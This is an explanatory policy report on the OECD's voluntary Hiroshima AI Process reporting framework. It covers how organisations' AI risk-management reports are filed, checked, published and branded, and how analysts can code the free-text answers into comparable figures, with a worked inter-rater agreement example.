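# Voluntary AI safety reports to the OECD as evidence for policy

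## What are the OECD's voluntary AI reports, and who asked for them?

The OECD's voluntary AI reports are questionnaires in which companies and other organisations describe, under their own names, how they manage the risks of the AI systems they build or use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has collected and published them since 2025. The questions follow a code of conduct that the Group of Seven (G7) issued in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. There were 25 reports in 2025 and another 31 between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

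The G7 consists of the governments of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no permanent staff, and its presidency passes to another member every year, so a project meant to outlast one presidency needs another organization to host it. The OECD has a permanent staff, the Secretariat, which runs the reporting scheme and writes the analyses of it.

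The OECD cannot regulate companies. It gathers data, compares countries and drafts recommendations, which governments may follow or ignore. The G7 wanted a voluntary scheme, so the OECD did not need regulatory power, and it was already established in the field. Its 2019 Recommendation on AI was the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, as the OECD (2024) noted when it announced a trial of the questionnaire. The G7 based its own code on the principles in that Recommendation.

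### From Hiroshima to version 2.0

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. The communiqué, which appears in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), gave them until the end of the year and told them to work with the OECD. This became the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Its main product for companies came out on 30 October 2023: the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The Code of Conduct lists 11 actions for organisations to take:

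1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment.
3. Publicly report what systems can and cannot do, and which uses suit them.
4. Share information and report incidents to others, including governments.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
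7. Help users identify AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on safety, security and social risks.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The text is quite specific in places. The first action, for example, lists weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves among the risks that testing should cover. But many of the actions are qualified with phrases like "where appropriate", and the text sets no thresholds for judging whether an organisation has complied. The G7 meant organisations to follow the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 also promised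 to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and others, but gave no date.

The request to the OECD came the following year, under Italy's G7 presidency. On 15 March 2024 the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers, meeting in Verona and Trento, pledged to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code, with the OECD's support. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually called the Trento Declaration, gives two reasons for monitoring: to foster accountability, and to "understand the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct". A G7 working group then asked the OECD to find suitable mechanisms, and the G7 leaders confirmed the plan at their summit in Apulia.

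Working with experts in business, universities and civil society, the OECD helped draft a questionnaire and piloted it from 19 July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and consultancies that audit AI. None came from France or Italy. The pilot tested the questions and did not assess the safety of the participants' systems. The G7 kept the answers confidential to encourage candour, so what the public knows of the pilot comes from a summary, the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024).

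Participants liked the draft's coverage and its closeness to the Code, but 14 of the 20 asked the OECD to merge repetitive questions, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples. Nine asked for explanations of terms they found ambiguous, including "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of them worried about exposing confidential or commercially sensitive information. According to the summary, some participants also wanted different levels of disclosure, so that an organisation could contribute to combined results without publishing its own answers.

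The G7 and the OECD took up only part of this. Version 1 of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, still used "unreasonable risks" in its first question without defining it, and set no limit on length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from two Washington research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that the first reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third of the reports answered some questions by referring to an earlier answer, which suggests that the questions were still repetitive.

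The OECD launched this version on 7 February 2025, in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD (2025) announced that thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The deadline for the first round was 15 April. The first 19 reports came out in April, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, or at the beginning of May, according to Bogen and colleagues. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists all of the thirteen companies except Amazon as reporters. The other seven reporters included the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, several small firms and a preparatory school.

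Governments gathered support for the wider process through the HAIP Friends Group, which included 57 countries and one region by January 2026. Members endorse the aims of the process, but their membership does not commit any company to report.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency and after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) wanted to bring in smaller firms and organisations that use AI without developing it. The new questionnaire is simpler, partly because it offers tick-box options alongside space for written answers. It also has new questions about AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The OECD's first findings on version 2.0 are based on the 31 reports received by September, and a fuller analysis will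 cover reports received by 15 January 2027.

### What the questionnaire asks

Both versions have the same seven themes. For each theme, the table gives one shortened question from the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* and the actions of the Code that the theme belongs to.

| Theme | Actions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How do you define the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable"? |
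| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | What security measures do you use when you test AI systems? |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you publish documents on what your systems can do, their limits and their proper uses? |
| Organisational governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you keep internal records of how you dealt with reported incidents? |
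| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | Do you use labels, watermarks or detection tools that let users identify AI-generated content? |
| Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | In which areas, such as safety or interpretability, do you advance research? |
| Advancing human and global interests | 9 | Do you support education that helps people understand advanced AI? |

An action can come up under more than one theme. The tenth, on technical standards, comes up under five of the seven themes, while the ninth has a theme to itself. A reader checking how far an organisation follows one action may therefore have to collect the evidence from several parts of its report.

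In version 2.0, the OECD also asks each organisation to state its role. A developer builds an AI model or an application that runs on one, a deployer puts such an application to use, and one organisation can be both. The role affects which answers are sensible. A hospital that buys an AI tool, for example, has no training data to describe and no model weights to protect (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model).

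### How a report differs from a system card

Many AI companies publish a model card or system card when they release a product. The card describes what one model or system can do, where it fails, and how it scored in safety tests. The third action of the Code asks for such documents with every significant release. A HAIP report covers the organisation instead. Bogen and colleagues describe it as a bird's-eye view of how an institution develops and deploys AI.

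When a developer releases a new model, the system card would normally give the results of the developer's tests on that model. The developer's HAIP report would describe who can approve a release, what evidence they must see, and which safeguards must be in place first. Someone choosing between two products needs the card, while the report is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a company has a settled procedure or how procedures differ between companies. The report is poor evidence about any single product, because the OECD invites updates once a year and a developer may release several models in between.

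Reporting organizations have not strictly separated company-wide practice from documentation of specific models. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 described company-wide practice, ten mixed the two, and one dealt mainly with models.

### What the reports are for

The G7 and the OECD have given the scheme several purposes, which require different data. When it announced the 2024 pilot, the OECD said the finished framework would make measures against AI risks more transparent and easier to compare, and help identify and spread good practice. At the 2025 launch, the OECD also described the scheme as a way to monitor how the Code is applied.

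Suppose a company writes that outside experts attack its models before release to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. That statement already provides some transparency because it is public, and customers, journalists or the company's own staff can hold the company to it.

Readers can compare two companies' answers only if the companies mean the same thing by "outside" and "before release" and are describing the same sort of system. Otherwise, two identical sentences may describe a month's work by an independent laboratory and an afternoon's work by a contractor.

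To spread good practice, the OECD needs detailed reports that explain how a company chose its experts, how much access they had, what they found, and whether the fixes lasted. Other firms would learn more from one thorough account than from twenty short ones, even if the company was not typical.

Monitoring the Code requires regular reports from all the organisations that have committed to it, and some assurance that the reported red-teaming took place. The OECD does not provide that assurance. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that a report is complete but does not verify its substance.

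The ministers at Trento also wanted to know whether the Code has any effect. To find out, an analyst would have to establish whether a company started red-teaming because of the Code or would have done it anyway. That requires knowing what the company did before 2023, or how it compares with similar companies that never signed up. Neither version of the questionnaire has a question about when or why an organisation adopted a practice. The OECD's launch announcements of 2025 and 2026 do not mention measuring the Code's effect as an aim.

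### What "aggregate analysis" means

A government official who wants to know what companies do about a certain risk will rarely read every report. The Secretariat therefore produces aggregate analysis, which combines the reports into counts, shares and descriptions of common patterns. For example, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) shows that 26 of the 31 organisations that had reported under version 2.0 build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks that agents bring.

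The percentage depends on which organisations the Secretariat included in the total. The same 20 organisations would be 65% of all 31 that reported, but that figure would count five organisations as lacking a practice they may not need. The 20 were fairly easy to count because the questionnaire has a box for such practices. The same analysis finds that eight of the 26 look beyond the model when they assess risk, to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. No box covers that, so somebody had to read the written answers and decide which qualified. Both figures are based on what organisations wrote about themselves, and include only those that chose to report.

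## What does the OECD publish, and what does it check first?

Organisations file their reports with the OECD through an online form. The Secretariat checks that each report is complete, publishes it in full and later includes it in an analysis. KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, has gone through this process twice, in April 2025 under version 1 and in mid-2026 under version 2.0. It has also described how it prepared its first report.

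### Filing a report

Under the OECD's rules for version 1, an organisation can report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative that has since joined forces with the OECD), or that has adhered to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. KDDI qualifies because Japan is in the OECD. But Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries in the HAIP Friends Group whose organisations could not report, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) belong to the European Union, and Bogen and colleagues were unsure whether the EU's own adherence to the Recommendation made organisations there eligible.

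Someone at the organisation then opens an account. For version 1, the OECD asked for that person's name, job title and work email address to authenticate the answers. Only OECD project staff can see these details.

During the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD estimated that the questionnaire takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how much information is available and how much coordination the answers need. In a large company, the coordination could easily take longer than the writing. In *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, a guide for organisations that want to report, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) recommend involving management and the technical, legal, communications and human resources departments. The OECD supplies a Word copy of the questions to circulate inside the organisation.

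In the same handbook, KDDI describes how it prepared its first report. Staff gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. The staff then checked the drafts by hand, consulted colleagues and got executives' approval. The company liked this method partly because it avoided any problem with confidential material.

Version 1 and the pilot of version 2.0 required an organisation to attest, on submission, that its information was accurate and true to the best of its knowledge. This is a fairly weak promise, because an honest mistake does not break it and it applies only to the day of submission. The OECD's disclaimer for the finished version 2.0 instead emphasises that, by submitting, organisations confirm they have all necessary internal authorisations and take sole responsibility for the content, including its accuracy.

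### The Secretariat's checks

According to the OECD's FAQ for the 2.0 pilot, the Secretariat checks three things before publication: that the organisation's country is eligible, that the organisation has answered every question, and that any supporting material, such as a linked web page, opens. Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) shows that the procedure has included checks for completeness and working links from the start.

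A report can pass these checks with little in it. Most questions in version 2.0 of the OECD's form are compulsory, but many accept "not applicable" as an answer. For example, an organisation can tick "not applicable" for the question on programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, then type the same words in the field for links and details. Another question has a table of practices at each stage of a system's life, and organisations may leave blank any stages that do not apply.

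These options are sensible, since many questions do not fit every organisation. Bogen and colleagues mention that TELUS Digital marked several sections of its first report as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. But the Secretariat does not assess substance, so it would not challenge an organisation that used the same answer to avoid an awkward question. The link check can catch a dead link, but not a live page unrelated to the answer.

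### What appears on the public list

On 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list had 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. It gives each organisation's name and country, along with the report's reporting period and publication date. Readers can open the full text of each report and search the list by keyword, country or reporting period.

The reporting period is a calendar quarter, and it seems to show roughly when the organisation filed, not the months its answers describe. All 31 reports filed between June and September 2026 have the same publication date, 2 October. KDDI probably waited at least three months for its second report to appear, since the reporting period is the second quarter. For the early reports, the publication date seems to mean something else. The date for MGOIT, a small Romanian firm, is 15 February 2025, well before the OECD released the first reports, so it is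 more likely to be the day MGOIT submitted its report.

Organisations must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months, according to the FAQs for the pilot and version 1. When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) instead "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had gone more than a year without a new report: ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. Five of them (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) had pledged in May to complete the new version. Most of the other 16 also took more than 12 months to report again, although they could not have used version 2.0 before its launch in May.

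The OECD keeps old reports on the list beside the new ones, which helps anyone who wants to compare an organisation's answers over time. However, the list does not mark reports as out of date or show changes between yearly reports. Ema and colleagues note that the Japanese telecommunications company NTT submitted an update in September 2025, but the list has only one NTT entry for that year, dated 11 April, and does not show the update.

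### When the reports reach an analysis

The OECD planned to publish its first analysis in June 2025. Its full review, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, came out that September and covered 20 reports, including KDDI's. The OECD has since written that the review analysed all 25 reports from 2025, but this cannot be right, because five of them, including Amazon's, are dated between October and December. Amazon has not filed again, so none of the OECD's analyses so far has included Amazon.

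The OECD originally asked for reports for the second review by 1 September 2026, and that date was still on the scheme's main page, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, during September. By 23 November the OECD had moved the deadline to 15 January 2027. It did not explain the change, but fewer than half of the organisations that pledged in May had a report on the list by the end of November, so the extra months could bring in many more reports.

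The two short analyses the Secretariat has published in the meantime carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the OECD's. The four reports that the OECD published in November came too late for these analyses but in time for the review. The OECD's analysis of AI agents quotes an unnamed firm with fewer than ten employees on how it assesses AI tools. The firm's report is public, but readers have to search for it to see the quotation in context.

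### What organisations leave out

In the version 1 disclaimer, the OECD told organisations that they were responsible for accuracy and "should not include confidential or proprietary data". It made the warning much stronger for version 2.0, where organisations "must not" include confidential, proprietary, personal or otherwise sensitive information and are responsible for anything they disclose, even by accident. The OECD adds that it does not review, screen, verify or redact the content before publication.

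Companies therefore cannot rely on the Secretariat to catch a customer's name or an unfixed security flaw that they include by mistake. In practice, their lawyers and executives review the answers before they are submitted, so the public data set holds only what they are willing to release.

The OECD bars only confidential and sensitive material and welcomes unpublished information. KDDI applied a stricter standard, describing reliance on publicly available information as a principle of the scheme. If other companies do the same, many reports will mainly collect information that was already public. This would save readers from searching a dozen company web pages, but the reports may add little to what a determined researcher could have found.

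*Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, an article based on interviews with 11 of the first 19 organizations to report, describes uncertainty about how much to disclose as a recurring theme. When a company is unsure, a cautious legal department will usually leave information out.

Companies probably hold back some of the information that policymakers would most like to have, such as descriptions of serious incidents, results of failed tests and details of security weaknesses. The questionnaire has hardly any questions that request it. The question about incident records, for example, has a follow-up on how an organisation keeps and uses them, but none on what they contain.

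Companies' caution about disclosure also makes gaps in their reports hard to interpret. The form has boxes for "no", "not applicable" and "other", but none for a practice that an organisation has but does not want to disclose. If a company leaves a box on insider threats unticked, it may have no safeguards against them, or its security team may have objected to telling potential attackers about its safeguards. The OECD could add a box for withheld answers, which would let analysts tell some of these cases apart without learning what was withheld.

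### Requests for more information, and delisting

Two provisions would give the OECD more than the organisation chose to publish, or let it act when a report turns out to be wrong. It may request additional supporting information that stays out of public view. It may also remove an organisation from the web page of the HAIP Brand, the scheme's mark for participants, on any of four grounds:

- The organisation was not in an eligible country.
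- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It did not respond in time when the OECD asked for a complementary submission between yearly reports.
- It acted in a way that does not fit its report, or gave information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge.

Both provisions were in the FAQ for version 1 and the FAQ for the 2.0 pilot. The pilot FAQ was still online in June 2026, after the finished version launched. The provisions are not in the finished version's disclaimer, questionnaire or launch notice. The OECD has not announced that it dropped them, so they may still apply. The table compares the rules across the three stages, and its last column covers those three documents.

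| Rule | Version 1 | Pilot of 2.0 | Finished 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OECD publishes reports in full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organisations attest to accuracy | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned, but they take sole responsibility |
| Organisations report every year | Required | Required | Invited |
| The OECD may request non-public information | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| The OECD may delist an organisation | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
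| Listing is not endorsement or certification | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There is no public record that the OECD has used either provision. Requests for non-public information would leave no public trace. A delisting should be visible, but the OECD has not announced one. All 24 reports in the appendix that Bogen and colleagues published in January 2026 are still on the public list, as is the twenty-fifth, from the Indian company Infosys. This does not rule out a delisting, because the rules concern the brand page and do not mention removing the report. Still, nine organisations have met the second ground, which the OECD could establish from dates alone.

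The OECD's power to request information is limited. An organisation that ignores a request for a complementary submission risks delisting, but refusing to hand over non-public information is not one of the four grounds for delisting. The OECD also has not said how it would use such information.

The fourth ground for delisting is the most demanding rule in the scheme. Under it, a company's report becomes a standard for the company's own behaviour. If a company reported that outside experts test every model before release, and then released one without such tests, the OECD could delist it. But it would have to learn of the breach from a journalist, a regulator or an employee, and the FAQ contains no procedure for complaints and no right of reply. The rule may also encourage vague answers. A company that promises only to test models "where appropriate" can hardly act against its report, while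 one that gives a detailed account of its tests takes a real risk. (How far outsiders can establish whether a report is true is a separate question.)

### What the HAIP Brand means

Before the scheme began, the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) proposed a brand to identify organisations taking part in the reporting framework. The brand combines a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots shaped like a neural network. The OECD displays it on a web page with the participants' names and logos.

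A listing shows that an organisation has committed to the Code of Conduct and completed the questionnaire. The OECD states that a listing is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or AI systems, or a certification that the organisation complies with the Code. Taking part also does not count as compliance with any other framework.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes the brand more favourably, as representing "a global commitment to transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices". It invites organisations to demonstrate their policies by reporting regularly. A reader who sees only this page could take the brand for a mark of quality.

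The difference matters because companies hope to gain customers and investors by taking part. Ema and colleagues interviewed organisations that had submitted reports, and they list greater trust from international partners among the benefits. They add that small firms can show international credibility without the kind of audit required for certification under an international standard. The lack of an audit appeals to small firms, but it also means that buyers learn little from the brand. A buyer who wants to know how a supplier handles risk still has to read the report. Ema and colleagues describe the report as initial material for checking a supplier, with more detailed exchanges to follow.

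*Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* proposed letting organisations use a HAIP logo to indicate participation. If companies put it on their own websites and sales material, the OECD's disclaimers, which are on the OECD's site, would not appear with it. Adding a line of text to the logo, such as "has published a report", would be a simple remedy.

### What the OECD could add without new powers

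The OECD could make the reports considerably more useful as data without verifying anything, most obviously by publishing a downloadable table with a row for each organisation and a column for each question. It collects the answers through an online form, so it presumably already has the tick-box answers in a suitable format. The public list offers no such download, so anyone who wants to repeat one of the Secretariat's counts has to open each report and copy out the answers.

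Bogen and colleagues asked for filters by type of organisation, size and topic. Version 2.0 collects each organisation's role and, optionally, its size, but readers still cannot filter the list by either. The missing filters are a nuisance now, with 60 reports, and would seriously hinder readers if there were several hundred.

Linked pages are a harder problem because a company can rewrite or delete one the day after the Secretariat checks that it opens, which changes the report without anyone editing it. About a third of the first 24 reports relied heavily on links, and some organisations used them in place of an answer. The list shows no archived copies. The Secretariat could save a dated copy of each page when it checks the link, if organisations had to give permission as a condition of submission. Bogen and colleagues suggested a partial solution that needs no archive, in which organisations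 paste the relevant text into the report and briefly explain any remaining links.

The OECD keeps old reports online, which provides a partial record of changes. A reader can compare KDDI's 2025 and 2026 reports, although the questions changed in between. A full record would also need a dated copy of every version, including updates like NTT's, with the altered answers marked. Permanent identifiers would help because organisations do not always report under the same name. OpenAI is listed as both "OpenAI" and "OpenAI Opco, LLC", so a program that matched reports by name would treat it as two companies.

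Bogen and colleagues also want reports to state whether an independent auditor has examined any part of them, and if so who, when, and what they found. The OECD could add a question about this and publish the answers as it does all the others, without having to commission or judge an audit. It could also publish a yearly count of its requests for non-public information and of its delistings, even if both numbers were zero.

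## How are written answers turned into figures that can be compared?

In version 1, organisations answered nearly every question in their own words, so anyone who wanted figures had to read the reports and classify the answers. In version 2.0, organisations classify some of their own answers by ticking boxes. In both versions, someone has to decide whether a company's practice fits a category, and others may not be able to see how they decided.

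### What 39 open questions produced

The OECD's first questionnaire had 39 items, and only one, about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, offered a yes-or-no answer. Many of the others combined several questions. One covered whether the organisation uses metrics to evaluate risk, whether a wide range of people can report vulnerabilities and incidents to it, and whether it has incentives for responsible disclosure. A company could answer that item with two paragraphs about its metrics and no mention of incentives.

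Bogen and colleagues have published the most detailed independent account of the reports. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and people from civil society and major developers and deployers. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. The survey is therefore useful for collecting complaints and suggestions but cannot show how common an opinion is among AI companies.

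Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, give money to Brookings, and one co-author of the study had joined Amazon Web Services by the time of publication, according to the study's disclosures. These ties hardly affect the study's page counts, which anyone can check against the public reports, but they are a reason for caution about its judgements of how well the scheme works.

The 24 reports total 500 pages, according to the page counts in the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. The median is 17.5 pages and the range is 9 to 60. All nine Japanese reports have between 10 and 18 pages, while five of the seven American ones have at least 23. Company size does not explain the differences very well. Anthropic wrote 10 pages, while MGOIT, which has fewer than ten employees, wrote 22. TELUS Digital's report is the second longest, at 43 pages, although the company marked several sections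 as not applicable.

Report length affects these counts because a longer report has more room to mention any given practice. If an analyst simply counts mentions, Microsoft, with a 60-page report, has an advantage over a company that does the same things and describes them in 12 pages.

The reports also differ in what they describe. Bogen and colleagues classed 13 as company-wide, ten as hybrid and one as mainly about models. They also found that eight organisations wrote primarily as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten mixed the two perspectives or took another approach. So when two companies write that they test "our systems", one may mean a single language model and the other a hundred products that run on other developers' models.

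Those counts depend on how the researchers coded the reports. They had to decide how much material about a specific model makes a report a hybrid, and another reader might have chosen a different threshold. The appendix lists the length of each report and the size of each organisation, but not the scope or role that the researchers assigned to it, so readers cannot tell which 13 reports were coded as company-wide.

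### What companies thought the questions meant

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Seven were Japanese companies (KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten), and the other four were Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. The three researchers, all at Japanese universities, held the interviews online in April and May 2025. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on each company, usually with one or two of the people who had drafted its answers. The interviewees spoke as individuals and anonymously.

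The researchers also approached the remaining eight organisations, including Anthropic, TELUS and several very small firms, but could not arrange interviews, in some cases because nobody replied. The findings therefore come mostly from large companies, particularly Japanese ones. The paper is preliminary and attributes views to "some" or "many" interviewees without giving counts.

The researchers identified five audiences the companies had written for, and a company's choice of audience influenced what it put in its report.

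| Audience | What companies wanted | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | Recognition, and a say in emerging norms | Stresses agreement with international principles |
| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence on future rules | Explains governance and readiness for oversight |
| Business clients and technical partners | Clear contracts and responsibilities | More technical, with detail on testing |
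| General public | Trust and a good reputation | Plain language and familiar examples |
| The company's own staff | Shared understanding across departments | Much of the benefit comes from preparing it |

Many interviewees found the intent of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. Some could not tell whether the OECD wanted information about particular models or about company-wide policy. Companies that both develop and use AI were unsure which role to answer from. Firms that sell to other businesses also had difficulty because they had plenty of documentation for clients but little experience of explaining themselves to consumers.

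Ema and colleagues also noticed that companies used common words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses. This is a serious problem for counting answers, because a search for "safety" would find nearly every report, but the matches would not all be about the same thing.

Some interviewees nevertheless saw an advantage in the OECD's broad definition of "advanced AI systems", because it let companies report on small language models, systems that look up documents before they answer, and AI agents without waiting for a new questionnaire. Others, after reading their competitors' reports, wanted a word or page limit. One participant thought the scheme needed some consistency to stay credible.

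### The trial ranking

On 3 June 2025 the researchers presented their findings at a meeting at the University of Tokyo. Most of the interviewees attended, along with government officials, academics and members of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The researchers showed participants criteria for evaluating reports and a sample ranking, and some objected strongly.

According to *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, the objectors feared that simplistic rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part, and turn the reports into displays of performance. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first year's results, adds that a ranking could penalise honesty. A company that admits it has no procedure for some risk might score lower than one that answers with a vague paragraph.

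Ema and colleagues came to share much of this concern. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, if a score rewarded companies for each technical standard they mention, they would mention more standards. Ema and colleagues recommend giving companies credit for openness when they report. They would have evaluators consider a company's industry and cultural setting, and would leave audits to mechanisms outside the scheme.

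At least some of the objections came from people whose companies would have been ranked, so they had an interest in the outcome. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They add that without comparison, a company with unusually good practices gets little credit because outsiders cannot tell it from the rest. Still, the worry about participation is reasonable, because reporting is voluntary and a company that dislikes its rank can stop.

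The extent of the opposition is unclear. Ema and colleagues write of "some participants", whereas the OECD describes "broad agreement" against competitive ranking, perhaps because it had also heard from other companies. The Tokyo paper does not reproduce the criteria or the sample ranking, so outsiders cannot judge whether the objections would also apply to a more careful ranking.

Aggregate analysis avoids most of this dispute because it gives totals without ranking companies. But it takes much the same work as a ranking, because an analyst has to decide whether each company has a practice before counting how many do. A table of those decisions could easily be turned into a ranking.

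### Coding, step by step

The OECD's summary of the first 20 reports has few figures. "Most" organisations tell users when AI is involved, "many" use adversarial testing, and "a small number" are exploring the security of artificial general intelligence. With 20 organisations, "most" could mean 11 or 19. To replace such words with numbers, analysts have to code the answers.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many organisations bring in outsiders to attack their AI systems before release. The work would go roughly as follows.

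1. **Choose the unit.** The analyst is counting organisations, so a report that mentions outside testers four times counts once.
2. **Write the rule.** It has to settle who is an outsider (a contractor? a sister company?), what counts as an attack, and whether a plan or a pilot project is enough.
3. **Decide where to look.** If the readers follow links to other pages, companies with large public websites will collect more yeses. If they do not, a company that gave a link in place of an answer will count as a no.
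4. **Test the rule.** The analyst tries it on a few reports and rewrites it where it does not give a clear result.
5. **Use two readers.** Each classifies every report without seeing the other's decisions.
6. **Compare and settle.** The readers measure how often they agreed, then resolve their differences by discussion or ask a third person to decide.
7. **Publish the count with the rule.** Other people can then repeat the work or try a different definition.

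Most of the difficulty is in the second step, deciding whether an answer counts as a yes or a no. Suppose the question is whether a company uses external red-teaming. One invented answer is "We work with external partners to evaluate our models", but the partners may have run a standard benchmark without attacking anything. Another is "We are extending our red-teaming programme to independent experts", but the experts may not have started work. Either answer could be a yes under a loose rule and a no under a strict one.

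Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in place from planned or piloted ones in their reports. The handbook by Ema and colleagues advises organisations to label each measure as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented, which would remove much of the guesswork if every organisation did it.

### How far two readers agree

Suppose two readers apply the rule to 31 answers, one from each organisation, with these results.

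| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| First reader: no | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 31 |

They agree on 26 of the 31 answers, or 84%. Two people who classified the answers at random would also agree quite often, so a statistic called Cohen's kappa is used to correct for the agreement expected by chance.

The first reader said yes 21 times and the second 20 times. If they had handed out the same numbers of yeses at random, they would both have said yes to about 13.5 answers (21 × 20 ÷ 31) and both said no to about 3.5 (10 × 11 ÷ 31). Chance alone would therefore give agreement on about 17 answers. The readers actually agreed on 26, which is 9 more than chance, and the most they could have gained over chance was 14. Kappa is 9 divided by 14, or about 0.64. In general:

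κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.839 − 0.552) ÷ (1 − 0.552) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. No minimum value is universally accepted. Many researchers would accept 0.64 in exploratory work but would want a value closer to 0.8 before relying on the result.

Both readers said yes to 18 organisations, and at least one of them said yes to 23. Depending on how they settle the five disputed answers, the published figure could be from 58% to 74%. Their separate totals, 21 and 20, are close only because the disagreements nearly cancel out. These results could give a minister a rough share, but they are not reliable enough for a buyer who wants to know about one particular company.

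Kappa can also mislead when almost every organisation reports a practice. Suppose both readers had said yes to 26 answers, never both said no, and split 3 and 2 on the rest as before. They would still agree 84% of the time, but kappa would fall to slightly below zero, because two people who say yes to nearly everything will agree that often by chance. It is therefore better to publish the whole table than kappa alone. Kappa also measures only consistency, so it can be high even when both readers misunderstand a technical term in the same way.

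The OECD does not appear to have published its coding method. Its questionnaires, its launch notice for version 2.0 and its summary of the 2025 findings contain no rules for classifying free-text answers and no measure of agreement between readers. The Secretariat may well have used careful rules internally, but unless these are published, nobody outside can tell how much a figure would change under another reasonable definition. The count of eight organisations that assess an agent's tools and connected systems, for example, might become six or eleven.

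The OECD could publish the rules with little effort, and checking its results has become much easier. A language model could apply a written rule to all the public reports within minutes. Researchers would still need to compare a sample of the model's decisions with those of human readers, because running the model twice tests only whether its decisions are consistent.

### Why silence is not a no

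An organisation that does not mention a practice in a free-text answer may not have it, or may have described it under another question, put it on a linked page, thought it too obvious to mention, considered it irrelevant to its intended audience, or kept it confidential. Version 1's broad questions made this problem worse. For example, one question was what practices an organisation uses to identify and evaluate risks, and nobody would expect a complete list in reply.

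Bogen and colleagues found that many smaller developers wrote in detail about risk assessment and testing but said little about governance. They suggest that these firms may have limited resources and less mature procedures. That is plausible, but a firm of eight people may also have little to report because its founder handles governance alone.

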